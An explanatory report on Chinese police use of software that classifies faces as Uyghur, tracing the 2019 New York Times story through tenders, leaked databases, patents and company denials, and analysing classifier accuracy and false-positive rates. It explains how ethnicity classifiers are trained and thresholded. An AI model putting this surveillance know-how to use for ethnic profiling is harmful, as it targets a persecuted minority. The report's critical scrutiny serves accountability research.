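# The New York Times's 2019 report on facial recognition used to profile Uyghurs across China

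## What the Times reported in 2019, and what later records show

In April 2019 The New York Times reported that police across China were using cameras and software to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance. The Uyghurs are a largely Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of about 11 million, most of whom live in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest. It was already well known that the authorities kept them under heavy surveillance there. The new information in Paul Mozur's article for the Times was that police in rich coastal cities and central provinces, far from Xinjiang, had also started looking for Uyghurs, and that the search was automated.

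The software in Mozur's story predicts a person's ethnic group from their face, without needing to identify them. This is ethnicity classification, though news stories usually call it facial recognition, which strictly means matching a face to a stored image to establish who the person is. The Chinese industry sells ethnicity classification as "minority recognition", and in practice the minority is often the Uyghurs.

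### Xinjiang before the report

In 2009, clashes between Uyghurs and Han Chinese, the country's majority, killed hundreds of people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Extremists carried out a series of attacks, and the state responded with a "re-education" programme for Uyghurs. Since about 2017, according to the Indian news agency ANI, it has held a million or more of them in camps against their will. When Mozur's story came out, the current estimate was up to one million people, including members of other mostly Muslim minorities. A UN panel had cited that estimate, and AFP repeated it in a story about the Times report that Hong Kong Free Press carried. Beijing denies the accounts of mass detention and says it runs educational training centres to fight Islamic extremism. ANI adds that the number of people in the camps has since fallen considerably, while the number of Uyghurs with long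 prison sentences has risen sharply.

Surveillance grew along with the camps. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app from Xinjiang's central policing platform and judged the region's systems particularly intrusive. It also found their basic designs similar to what police were planning and building throughout China, so it was plausible in 2019 that methods used in Xinjiang might spread elsewhere.

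### The findings

The China Project's *'Automated racism'*, the fullest published summary of the Times story, lists the wealthy eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou and the coastal province of Fujian as areas where the Times reported that police were already using the technology on Uyghurs. The software ran on existing camera networks and marked the record of any passer-by it classified as Uyghur, so that officers could later search that person's movements.

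In one month of early 2019, a system run by the authorities in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, checked 500,000 times whether residents were Uyghurs. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since the start of 2018. One, in Shaanxi province, wanted smart cameras that "should support facial recognition to identify Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes".

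Mozur named the Chinese start-ups Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk, along with the camera maker Hikvision, in connection with the software. China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, did not answer the newspaper's faxed request for comment.

On Twitter he added that the police also used facial recognition to screen for drug users, the mentally ill and petitioners (people who take complaints to the authorities). The police need a list of known faces to find people in these groups, because their appearance doesn't identify them. The software picked out Uyghurs by appearance, without a list, so it could flag someone who had never come to police attention.

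The Sanmenxia figure of 500,000 counts checks, not the people scanned or the people classified as Uyghur. A system of this kind can check the same person repeatedly. Someone who passed one camera twice a day would add about 60 checks in a month, so some 8,300 such people could account for the whole total. Over 30 days, 500,000 checks is roughly one every five seconds, which a few busy cameras could manage. The China Project pointed out that it was unclear at the time how many of China's 11 million Uyghurs the police were tracking this way, and in which places overall.

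### What the evidence could support

Mozur talked to five people with direct knowledge of the systems and reviewed police databases, government procurement documents and the AI companies' advertising. These sources support different parts of the story, some more strongly than others.

The five insiders, whom the Times did not name, could explain what the systems were for and how officers used them, which paperwork rarely covers. But readers have to trust the newspaper about who they were, and what an insider knows about one city or supplier may not be true of others.

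A police database comes closest to proving that the software was used, rather than only planned or advertised. The Sanmenxia count of half a million checks presumably comes from such a database. But a log of checks doesn't show what happened after a match. An officer may have gone out to stop the person, or no one may have read the entry. Police data can also be poor. MERICS's *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection* describes an official database that broke basic rules of both data quality and security.

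Procurement documents are mostly tenders, in which an authority lists what it wants to buy and invites bids. Officials wrote the Shaanxi line themselves, for suppliers and with no foreign reader in mind, so it is good evidence of intent. It shows that a police force wanted software to distinguish Uyghurs from everyone else, but not whether anyone delivered the software, whether it worked or whether officers used it. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an analysis of some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to mid-May 2020, describes unprecedented purchasing by officials all over China, but calls the coordination of the resulting systems "partial at best" and their efficacy uncertain.

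Advertising is the weakest evidence of use, because sellers exaggerate. A company that puts Uyghur detection in a brochure expects customers for it, but the brochure shows little more than that.

The claim that police in many provinces wanted the software was based on official documents. The claim that police in Hangzhou, Wenzhou and Fujian were already using it seems to have been based more on the insiders and on databases closed to the public. The stories by AFP and The China Project don't corroborate either claim, since both retell the Times's report. An independent check requires records that other people found.

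### An open database in Beijing

The first later record surfaced by accident within weeks. In May 2019, the technology site TechCrunch described a database that a security researcher, John Wethington, had found online without a password. The data came from a "smart city" system (a network of cameras and other sensors) that monitored at least two small communities in eastern Beijing. Techzine reported that the larger was Liangmaqiao. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions, noted that the monitored area included the embassy district and that the facial data covered details such as beards and sunglasses.

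Udemans's *Security lapse exposed a Chinese smart city surveillance system* reports that the system recorded people's names, ID numbers, movements and ethnicities, and whether the police wanted them or had an interest in them. A column by Zak Doffman, which the Central Tibetan Administration reposted, quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the system used facial recognition to detect ethnicity and labelled people 汉族 (Han) or 维族 (Uyghur).

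The ethnicity labels in this database came from people's faces, which may not be true of an earlier leak. In February 2019 the researcher Victor Gevers found that SenseNets, a Chinese facial recognition company, had left a tracking database from Xinjiang open for months. Taipei Times (2019) reported that 54.9 percent of the people in it were listed as Han, 28.3 percent as Uyghur and 8.3 percent as Kazakh. But SenseNets also held government ID numbers, and Chinese identity papers state the holder's ethnicity, so the company could have copied the labels from those papers without classifying faces. The Beijing records also contained ID numbers, which leaves a little doubt about where their labels came from, but TechCrunch's description is fairly clear that software did the labelling.

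The database is very strong outside confirmation because it did not come from the Times's insiders and was part of a working system in Beijing, some 2,400 kilometres from Urumqi. But the scans covered only hundreds of people over several months, and nobody established who owned the database. Alibaba, whose cloud service hosted it, said only that it belonged to a customer. The entries on police interest suggest some link to the police without proving that they ran the system.

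### Twelve projects outside Xinjiang

Later in 2019, IPVM, a US research and trade publication on video surveillance, searched for tenders and found 12 government projects, all outside Xinjiang, that required software to detect Uyghurs.

| Date | Place | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Gansu province | Provincial police |
| August 2018 | Nan'an district, Chongqing | City and district police |
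| September 2018 | Jinyun county, Zhejiang | County purchasing centre |
| December 2018 | Jingbian county, Shaanxi | County police |
| December 2018 | Chaoyang district, Beijing | District police |
| By April 2019 | Lankao county, Henan | Not listed |
| April 2019 | Huaiyuan county, Anhui | County police |
| June 2019 | Yongtai county, Fujian | County police |
| July 2019 | Zibo, Shandong | District police |
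| September 2019 | Suqian, Jiangsu | Unclear |
| September 2019 | Yulin, Guangxi | Intermediate court |
| October 2019 | Qingdao, Shandong | Armed police unit |

(For Suqian, IPVM's list repeats the name of the Shaanxi county's police as the buyer, surely a slip.)

The 12 tenders are only partly independent of the Times's reporting. Mozur had read tenders too, and the 2018 Jingbian tender, from a Shaanxi police force, may be the one he quoted. But five of the 12 date from June 2019 or later, so he cannot have seen them when he wrote the story. Those five also show that officials kept asking for the feature in public documents after the story ran on the Times's front page.

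Buyers explicitly asked in their tenders for systems that could identify Uyghurs. Conor Healy of IPVM collected examples for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, and quotes several in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021). A buyer in Gansu wanted captured faces automatically labelled by age, gender and "ethnicity (Han and Uyghur)". A tender in Yulin used the same two ethnic categories. A project in Suqian, described in its Chinese title as a scheme to fit ageing housing estates with smart equipment, called for analysis of passers-by by age, ethnicity, gender, whether they wore glasses, and whether they were Uyghurs. Healy calls such tenders "commonplace" even outside Xinjiang.

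Some officials who filled in tenders for ordinary camera networks may have copied the Uyghur/non-Uyghur requirement from a template with little thought. According to ChinaFile, nine Party and government bodies issued a national policy in 2015 on "public safety video-surveillance construction, networking, and applications", and the projects in Nan'an, Chaoyang and Lankao have almost the same name. IPVM also found a draft national police standard that included a Uyghur/non-Uyghur line. Copying would make the requirement weaker evidence of what a particular county wanted, and stronger evidence that the demand came from higher up.

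The open database held scans from Liangmaqiao, which is in Chaoyang district, where the police put out their tender in December 2018. These were probably separate systems, both built or planned to sort Uyghurs from Han, because a network still out to tender in December is unlikely to have produced several months of scans by early May.

IPVM says there were "almost certainly" more than 12 projects, because tender documents stay online only for a limited time. Its list can therefore show how widely demand had spread, but not the total amount.

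### Shanghai, 2023

The next batch of documents came out five years after the Times report. *How Shanghai uses AI cameras to monitor and track Uyghurs* (2024), by the German outlet Table.Media, drew on five police tenders, spanning about six years, from Shanghai, several cities and counties in Zhejiang, and Chengdu in the southwest. According to ANI, all five mention the need to identify Uyghurs and raise an alert. The Chengdu tender, from 2022, also requires analysis of "racial characteristics". Of the 56 ethnic groups China recognises, the Uyghurs are the only one the police wanted the software to filter.

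The most recent and most detailed tender bears the stamp of the police in Xuhui, a central district of Shanghai. They wanted software that would use images from 3,700 cameras to work out where in the district Uyghurs were and whom they met, and alert officers in real time. The software also had to identify people with glasses or beards, and compare each face with the police's image database to retrieve more data immediately. Fourteen police stations, along with detention centres and traffic police offices, were to use it.

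Retellings have made this claim more definite. ANI's opening sentence says the authorities already use AI to track Uyghurs systematically, whereas Table.Media's own summary says they "plan to procure" the software. For Xuhui, though, IPVM's *Shanghai launches new Uyghur Ethnicity detection* (2024), published a month before Table.Media's story, interprets the evidence as showing more than a plan. It describes the project as "just implemented" and the 14 stations as "now equipped", dates the launch to late 2023, and says almost no Uyghurs live in the area.

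IPVM verified this from the project's documents, so the evidence is still documentary, though it comes from a later stage than a call for bids. IPVM also reports that the Xuhui police expect to capture 25.9 million faces a day, which is exactly 7,000 for each of 3,700 cameras. Such a round number looks like a planner's assumption about capacity rather than a measurement from cameras in operation.

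Björn Alpermann, a Xinjiang specialist at the University of Würzburg, said the practice must be commonplace because the tenders come from different parts of the country. He also said they refute Beijing's story that re-education has removed the danger of extremism and that Uyghurs can now live as normal citizens. Five documents in six years would be thin support for his first conclusion on their own, but with IPVM's 12 and the almost two dozen police departments in the Times report, they are enough to show persistent and widespread demand. His second conclusion does not depend on a large number of documents. In 2023, about six years after the camps opened, police in central Shanghai still wanted an alarm when a Uyghur walked by.

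Some later records that seem to confirm the Times's report concern other ways Chinese police find Uyghurs. In January 2022, ahead of the Asian Games in Hangzhou, the counter-terrorism department of the city's police invited bids for an intelligence system worth about $85,000. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* reports that the winning bid included a tracking system for Uyghur students, with alerts for "abnormal behavior". Hangzhou was one of the cities in Mozur's report, and a winning bid is better evidence than a tender. But the police can get students' names from a university, so they don't need cameras to guess which students are Uyghur. Introvigne's *Alibaba Monitors Trips to and from Xinjiang* describes a police system in Songjiang, another Shanghai district, that reports Uyghurs who come to the city. That system may also identify them without facial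 recognition.

Identity document checks already single out many Uyghurs. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* cites Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch as saying that Uyghurs often cannot find a hotel that will take them and typically face questioning when they travel by train. Ethnicity classification can also pick out people who have not shown an identity card.

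### The records of 2026

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), written for the Washington research group C4ADS, is the newest large study of Chinese surveillance purchases. It uses government and corporate records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Its executive summary reports that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment and are acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology. The summary does not mention ethnicity classification, so the study does little to bring the evidence up to date.

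There is one hint of it in Tatlow and Feng (2026). *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* lists some of the common official terms that the researchers searched for to find documents, including "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". C4ADS would have had little reason to search for this phrase unless Chinese officials wrote it, so some authority has probably asked for such an alarm. However, the paper gives no place or date for the phrase. The phrase also covers everyone who is not Han, and an identity card reader could trigger the alarm as easily as a camera.

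The study also could not show whether police in Hangzhou or Shanghai still look for Uyghurs, because it leaves out eastern China. Even in Xinjiang, C4ADS flagged a record only if it contained at least two of 165 search terms, Introvigne (2026) explains in *The Paper Trail of Repression*. This search found 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which listed the police as the buyer.

A leak in 2026 did come from outside Xinjiang. A researcher known as NetAskari found a test version of a police dashboard for Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, with real people's data in it. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes how the system tracked its targets down to the train seat and the ski-lift gate, and mentions no ethnic labels. The dashboard was for tracking foreigners, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that police weren't profiling Uyghurs.

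The latest direct evidence that can be dated is therefore the Xuhui project of late 2023, now three years old. In August, a few months before the project launched, The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reported that cameras with such a feature were still on sale. The lack of comparable evidence since then may mean that police have stopped asking for the feature, or only that they no longer do so in public. C4ADS warns that the authorities may keep their most sensitive contracts off government websites.

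## How software labels a face as Uyghur, and how often it errs

A camera system can use a passer-by's face or identity card to look up their ethnic group in a stored record, or it can predict the group from their appearance.

### The record and the face

In the summer of 2019 Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned her identity card at a mall checkpoint in Xinjiang and looked into the camera. An alarm went off and guards pulled her aside. Zhou belongs to the Hui, a Chinese Muslim group, but Darren Byler writes in ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) that in her oversized sunglasses and chunky silver earrings she could pass as Han. She was supposed to say she had left her card at home whenever she was outside her police precinct, and act like a rich student with no time for mall security, but that day she forgot.

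Zhou had spent time in a re-education camp and needed permission to visit other parts of town. A system linked to the local police detected that she had left her area. Her card set off the alarm, and would have done so however she dressed. Software that looked for Uyghur faces would probably have ignored her, since she isn't Uyghur and people took her for Han.

A camera can also find someone's record without a card, through face recognition. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specification of comparision and retrieval distance function for face feature* (2021), a standard that the city's police proposed, sets out the calculation. Software turns each face image into a "feature vector", a list of up to 1,024 numbers, and computes the distance between two such lists. One permitted measure is the cosine distance:

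distance = 1 − (x₁ · x₂) ÷ (|x₁| × |x₂|)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two vectors, and the distance is zero when they point in the same direction. The distance should be smaller for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. A search returns the closest faces on file. If the file lists an ethnic group, the police then know it, but the calculation itself does not involve ethnicity.

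### From training photos to a police alert

Healy told the Uyghur Tribunal that ethnicity classification is a distinct technology with its own development process, though companies often sell it as an extra feature of face recognition. Developers training face recognition need to know which pictures show the same person, but for a Uyghur classifier somebody has to label which pictures show Uyghurs. Healy estimates that this takes thousands of Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of work.

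That may be too high for a developer with access to police files, because Chinese identity records already pair a photograph with an ethnic group. Developers still need these labels, but they can save work by adapting an existing network. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), for example, adapts a 50-layer network to classify ethnicity.

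In training, the software predicts a group for each labelled face, compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The early layers respond to edges, corners and textures, and later ones to eyes, noses and the structure of the face. The last layer has one output for each group, so a Uyghur/non-Uyghur classifier needs only two. *Recognizing Semantic Features in Faces using Deep Learning* (2015) used five outputs for five broad ethnic groups, and a function called softmax to turn them into scores that add up to one.

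Software has to find a face in the video before classifying it. The Shaanxi Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification for Objects Attribute Description of Public Safety Video Analysis* (2024) describes the output that police in that province want. For each face, the system saves the whole scene, a small cropped picture, the time, the camera's code and the position of the face in the image. It then fills in the person's attributes. Gender, age range, hairstyle and whether the person wears glasses are compulsory, while the ethnicity code is optional.

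The network outputs a score for ethnicity, and the software compares that score with a threshold to assign a label. Healy found a programmers' guide from the cloud company Kingsoft that shows a 48.7% confidence that a sample face is Uyghur. The software would label that face Uyghur with a threshold of 40%, but non-Uyghur with a threshold of 50%. The Shaanxi list has a field for the ethnicity code but none for the score, so unless a system keeps the score elsewhere, an officer who searches the records later can't tell a borderline case from a clear one.

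Police can use the label for searches or immediate alerts, and the system in Shanghai's Xuhui district provides both. IPVM reports that the system stores the label with the picture and matches each capture to one of more than 50 million individual files in a city database. Those files probably state ethnicity already, so predicting it is most useful when a person has no file or the software fails to match them to one. IPVM says one purpose is to "track down unknown Uyghurs".

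### What the police standards ask for

The draft national standard with the Uyghur/non-Uyghur line came from the Ministry of Public Security in 2017. IPVM reports that the draft required only 70% accuracy. The ministry never published it, and Healy leaves open whether IPVM's disclosure was the reason.

A standard published in 2017, GA/T 1400.3—2017, calls for recording ethnicity and skin colour without naming any group. According to an IPVM passage in Techdirt's *China Pushing Explicitly-Biased Facial Recognition Standards* (2021), the published standards mention ethnicity only in terms of China's 56 official groups. But the face recognition company Bresee said on its website that the ethnicity code was for tracking Uyghurs and Tibetans. Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* describes another standard, GA/T 1756-2020, that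 sorts skin colour into white, black, yellow, brown and other. Those categories are too coarse to separate Uyghurs from Han reliably.

These documents list ethnicity detection only as "recommended", but a company that supplies copies of the standards told IPVM to treat "recommended" as mandatory. Some buyers did write the standards into their contracts. Asher-Schapiro's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* cites a November 2020 tender in which a small housing project in Beijing required cameras to meet a standard that allows sorting by ethnicity, skin tone and hairstyle. But it also quotes Greg Walton, who studies live Chinese police databases and has found that such fields are not always filled in. A system can therefore comply with the standard and still hold few ethnic labels.

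Healy describes another standard as asking for a confidence score, from 0 to 100, that a person belongs to an unnamed ethnic group. He calls it a Xinjiang standard, but the number he gives, DB4403/T 43—2020, begins with the code for Shenzhen, a city next to Hong Kong. The same code, DB4403, is on the cover of Shenzhen's face-matching standard and on the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *Security Requirements for Parking Lots* (2020), number 55 in that year's series.

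So Shenzhen issued the standard with that number, though this doesn't quite settle who asked for the score. Asher-Schapiro reports that IPVM had studied standards from both Xinjiang and Shenzhen, and Healy may have attached the Shenzhen number to a description of the Xinjiang document. If the number is right and the region is wrong, then Shenzhen, a rich city on the south coast, asked for a graded estimate of people's ethnicity.

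The Shaanxi Administration for Market Regulation put its standard into force in October 2024, about a year after the Xuhui project launched. The standard is the newest of these documents known to have an ethnicity field, and it comes from the province where police had sought cameras to tell Uyghurs from non-Uyghurs. But it doesn't mention Uyghurs, and its optional ethnicity field shows only that the police want systems that can store an ethnicity label.

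A new national standard for police video analysis, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Video and image analysis system for public security* (2025), has been in force since May 2026. Its table of contents lists performance requirements for recognising a target's attributes but doesn't name the attributes, so it doesn't show whether they include ethnicity.

### Why most flags can be wrong

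Even accurate software can produce mostly false positives when it searches for a small group in a large crowd. Suppose a system scans 500,000 faces, the same number as the monthly checks in Sanmenxia, and one scan in 1,000 is of a Uyghur. If the software labels 90% of each group correctly, it flags 450 of the 500 Uyghur scans and 49,950 of the 499,500 scans of other people, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

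The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)]

Here p is the share of scanned faces that belong to Uyghurs (the base rate), s is the share of Uyghur faces that the software labels correctly, and c is the share of other faces that it labels correctly. The table applies the formula to the same 500,000 scans.

| Uyghurs labelled correctly | Others labelled correctly | True flags | False flags | Uyghur scans missed | Share of flags that are right |
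|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 350 | 149,850 | 150 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 450 | 49,950 | 50 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 450 | about 500 | 50 | 47% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 300 | about 50 | 200 | 86% |

The 70% accuracy in the ministry's draft would be close to useless for alerts under these conditions. A high accuracy figure can also mislead, because software that labelled every face non-Uyghur would be 99.9% accurate on this crowd but would never identify a Uyghur.

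When Uyghurs are rare, c matters far more than s. If both start at 90%, detecting every Uyghur would add only 50 true flags, while raising c to 99.9% would remove about 49,450 false ones. Police can raise c with the same software by setting a higher threshold, but they then miss more Uyghurs. If they did this to the system that labels 99.9% of others correctly, false flags might fall from about 500 to about 50, and missed Uyghur scans might rise from 50 to 200 (last row).

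The best threshold depends on how the police use the label. If an alert sends officers into the street, a false one wastes their time, so the threshold should be high. It can be lower if they use the label to search stored images, because an officer can look through the results and discard the obvious mistakes, though the people wrongly labelled remain in the database as Uyghurs.

The same software is also more reliable at flagging Uyghurs where they make up a larger share of the people it scans. In the SenseNets database from Xinjiang, 28.3% of the people were listed as Uyghur. If a camera there saw the same mix, software that classified 90% of each group correctly would be right about 78% of the people it flagged as Uyghur. The Times reported that the technique had spread to eastern cities, where its flags are least reliable because few people there are Uyghur.

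The police in Xuhui expect 25.9 million face captures a day. If the software wrongly flagged only one capture in 1,000, it would produce about 26,000 false flags a day, or some 1,850 for each of the 14 police stations. No station could follow up that many, so either the software would have to be much more accurate or the police would have to filter its alerts. For instance, they could drop an alert when the face matches a file that lists the person as Han.

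The software would also wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, because if it misreads a face once, it will tend to misread it again. If the 500,000 scans were all of some 8,300 regular commuters, a false positive rate of one in 1,000 might mean about eight people flagged 60 times each, rather than 500 people flagged once.

### Published accuracy figures

The best-known published result for Uyghur faces is about 99% accuracy, far above 70%. It comes from a 2016 Sichuan University paper on sorting faces into Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese, which is summarized in *Anquan 安全*, the Xinjiang Documentation Project's collection of summaries of Chinese security research. *DeepEthnic* (2019), which surveys earlier classifiers, gives the same average for what appears to be the same experiment. In the illustrative crowd, 99% accuracy for both groups would produce 495 true flags and 4,995 false ones, so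 about one flag in 11 would be right.

The Sichuan researchers took their Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese faces from surveillance cameras in railway stations and shopping malls, so their results are less open to the common objection that laboratory tests use posed, well-lit portraits. But the database is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test or check how the researchers built it. If most of the Uyghur faces had come from one station and most of the Han faces from another, for example, the network could have scored well by picking up differences in lighting or camera angle. The three categories also don't fit everyone. A Kazakh from Xinjiang is Chinese but neither Han nor Uyghur, and the software would still have to put that person in one of the three groups.

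The best of four algorithms tested on Xinjiang University's XJU1 face database identified 93% of faces, according to the Xinjiang Documentation Project. This figure measures face recognition, so it is not evidence of how accurately software classifies ethnicity. The database has 7,683 images of Uyghurs, but they show only 197 people, with 39 pictures of each. A classifier trained on so few people could learn their individual features and do badly on other Uyghurs.

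High overall accuracy can also hide poor results for small groups. The network in *Recognizing Semantic Features in Faces using Deep Learning* was 92.24% accurate overall, mostly because white and East Asian faces dominated the data. Its precision, the share of its labels for a group that were right, was above 95% for those two groups but averaged only 61.52% across all five groups. If that is a simple average, precision for the other three groups averaged at most about 39%.

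Some of the cues a network uses may not be stable features of the face. In *Do They All Look the Same?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2016) trained networks to tell Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces apart. The networks reached 75.03% accuracy, compared with 38.89% for people and 33.33% for guessing. Fringes and smiles were among the most distinctive attributes. These help with photos people choose to post, but a commuter on a street camera may be wearing a hat that hides the fringe and is probably not smiling.

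IPVM expected "serious accuracy issues" with Uyghur detection because the differences between Uyghur and other faces are subtle and unreliable, and poor video makes them harder to see. Glasses, by contrast, are easy to detect because they sit in a known place on the face. IPVM based this on its tests of other video software, including gender detection, which is error-prone. It had not tested a Uyghur classifier, and none of the published figures comes from a police system in use.

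## What the companies said and did

In April 2019, the month of the Times report, news broke that SenseTime had sold its 51% stake in Tangli Technology, a policing business in Xinjiang. The buyer was Leon, a big supplier of surveillance technology in the region, with which SenseTime had set up the venture in November 2017. The China Project quotes the Financial Times as calling this the first time a major Chinese technology company had "opted out of operations in the region".

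The sale probably wasn't a response to Mozur's article, because the Financial Times had reported the sale by the day the article reached the front page. It seems to have changed little at Tangli. Leon said the venture would continue with its strategy and that its researchers had mastered the key technologies. The US Treasury later called Leon one of the key companies that helped build the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang's central policing system.

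The China Project's summary includes no reply to the Times from SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii or CloudWalk. Some of the firms' later statements are easier to check because they respond to specific documents that IPVM found.

### The "Uyghur alarm"

The best-known of these documents is a test report dated 8 January 2018 from Huawei, China's biggest technology company. Huawei tested whether Megvii's face recognition software would run on Huawei cameras, servers and cloud platform. According to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), the report lists dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's system, including a Uyghur alarm, which passed. The software also passed a check of its ability to determine ethnicity. Huawei had marked the file confidential but left it on its European website, where IPVM found it through Google. Huawei deleted the file soon after IPVM asked about it.

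Biometric Update, citing The Washington Post, reports that Huawei and Megvii both acknowledged the document. Huawei told IPVM the document was "simply a test" that had "not seen real-world application". Megvii said its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", and would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called the story "purely slander".

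Huawei's answer could be true. The report doesn't mention the software being in use, and passing a compatibility test shows only that the function existed and ran on that equipment. But the function's existence casts doubt on Megvii's answer, since a system with a Uyghur alarm among its basic functions does label an ethnic group. Huawei's online marketplace also offered a Megvii face recognition package and mentioned a completed compatibility test, so the two firms were marketing a joint product, though nothing shows that it included the alarm.

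Huawei lost a sponsorship deal with the French footballer Antoine Griezmann because of the story. A communications executive at Huawei Denmark resigned, telling a journalist that he couldn't explain the alarm. A week after the first report, Huawei said it did not "develop or sell systems that identify people by their ethnic group" and was investigating. IPVM asked for updates on the investigation. It was still updating its page in October 2021, but the page lists no result.

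### Patent applications

In January 2021 IPVM published patent applications that mentioned Uyghurs. Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had filed one of them in July 2018, describing a system that would classify passers-by as Han or Uyghur. According to a BBC report that the AI Incident Database carries in French, Huawei said Uyghur detection should never have been in the application and that it was amending the text.

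Megvii's application, from June 2019, listed five categories: Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur and unknown. Healy quotes a passage on connecting the system directly to facial recognition that the police had already built. SenseTime's application, from July, included the same five categories among its options and gave the example of a search for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard". Both companies filed after the Times had named them, and SenseTime filed about three months after the news that it had left Tangli.

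Megvii promised to withdraw its application, which it called "open to misunderstanding". It told CNN, in a story carried by the Californian station KION, that it had never developed software to label people by race or ethnicity, and would not develop or sell any. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the 2018 test. Biometric Update reports that Megvii also told IPVM that another of its filings predated the AI code of ethics it had adopted in mid-2019. A Megvii share prospectus had named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at Schneider Electric, as a member of the company's ethics committee, but he told IPVM that he had declined the invitation.

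SenseTime called its application "regrettable". According to ProPrivacy, it maintained that the technology was meant to cover "all ethnicities without prejudice".

The patent applications suggest that someone at each company thought Uyghur detection was worth including, but they don't show that a product exists, let alone that police use it. Companies file for ideas they never build, and they list variations to broaden their claims. SenseTime's application seems to do some of the latter, since it offers a Han/non-Han division as an alternative to the five categories.

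### Product guides and police standards

A guide for programmers is stronger evidence than a patent, because it explains how to use a function that the company offers. Healy found one from Dahua, the world's second-largest surveillance manufacturer, that listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" recognition. Dahua deleted the guide from its website after the discovery. A December 2019 Dahua document described "real-time Uyghur warnings" as a feature of its police software, and another from March 2020 mentioned a category of "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations".

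Alibaba's cloud division had a guide to software that could report whether a face was Uyghur. The guide tied the function to a service for screening online content, so Healy thinks it was meant to flag pictures and videos for review or removal. In December 2020, six days after its first story on the guide, IPVM reported that Alibaba had admitted developing the function.

Dahua denied a separate allegation that it had helped write police standards for sorting people by ethnicity, calling it "false". It told Asher-Schapiro that it had no part in "the database section of the document that mentions ethnic groups". The denial covers only that section, so Dahua may have worked on the rest of the document. The denial also doesn't address the company's own products. Hikvision, which IPVM also named as a contributor to the standards, replied that it respected human rights and did not oversee the operation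 of its products.

Biometric Update reported that Yitu co-wrote a 2020 police standard with Hikvision and Dahua. Dahua said in its defence that it had not worked on the standard's ethnicity field, and the same could be true of Yitu. Healy's catalogue of company documents has no entry for Yitu or CloudWalk, so the public evidence against them depends more on the Times's reporting and later US government statements.

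### Hikvision's promise to stop

Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, has claimed more than once to have dropped minority recognition. In May 2018 IPVM reported that at a conference in China the company had inadvertently shown software for detecting an "ethnic minority". One of Mozur's unnamed sources later told him that Hikvision had offered such a function but began phasing it out in 2018.

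In November 2019 IPVM found a camera on Hikvision's Chinese website that could analyse a person's "ethnicity (such as Uyghurs, Han)". The company advertised an accuracy of at least 90%, but in a city with few Uyghurs, most of the people flagged as Uyghur would still be misidentified. Google first indexed the page in April 2019, and the page gave the same date for its last update, so it is unlikely to be a leftover from before the phase-out. Hikvision declined to comment and deleted the page after IPVM asked about it.

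IPVM next found job advertisements for a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute", whose staff would label images and video at an armed police camp in Urumqi. Applicants had to be Han. Hikvision removed the advertisements, said the jobs served commercial projects, and denied that the institute existed. Healy says it is unclear which projects the jobs were for, and labelled images have many uses besides training an ethnicity classifier.

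Hikvision first addressed minority recognition directly in 2020, in a statement to the Danish newspaper Politiken. The company said the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group" and that a firmware update had removed it from current products. It also said the Times had already reported this in April 2019. But the Times had only one unnamed source for the phase-out, and the camera page stayed online for months after the article.

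IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* notes that Hikvision offered no proof of the removal. IPVM also suggests that the statement may have referred only to the older function, which sorted people into minority and non-minority. In that case, Hikvision could have kept selling Uyghur recognition without contradicting itself. The company declined to clarify.

In July 2022 Hikvision again said it had stopped. That December, authorities in Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, awarded a $6 million surveillance contract. IPVM obtained the 85-page document, and The China Project reports that it specified a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection as part of its "Standard Configuration". Hikvision didn't respond to IPVM's questions.

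IPVM concluded that Hikvision "can and does supply" the software, but the contract doesn't prove this. The China Project had to amend its article because the county had not awarded the contract directly to Hikvision. Whoever wrote the specification may have copied an old product description, and the text doesn't show what the installed equipment could do. Charles Rollet of IPVM was more careful when he told The China Project that the contract "raises concerns" about whether Hikvision had ever phased the technology out. That concern is justified because a buyer was still paying for Uyghur detection as a standard Hikvision feature four years after the phase-out supposedly began.

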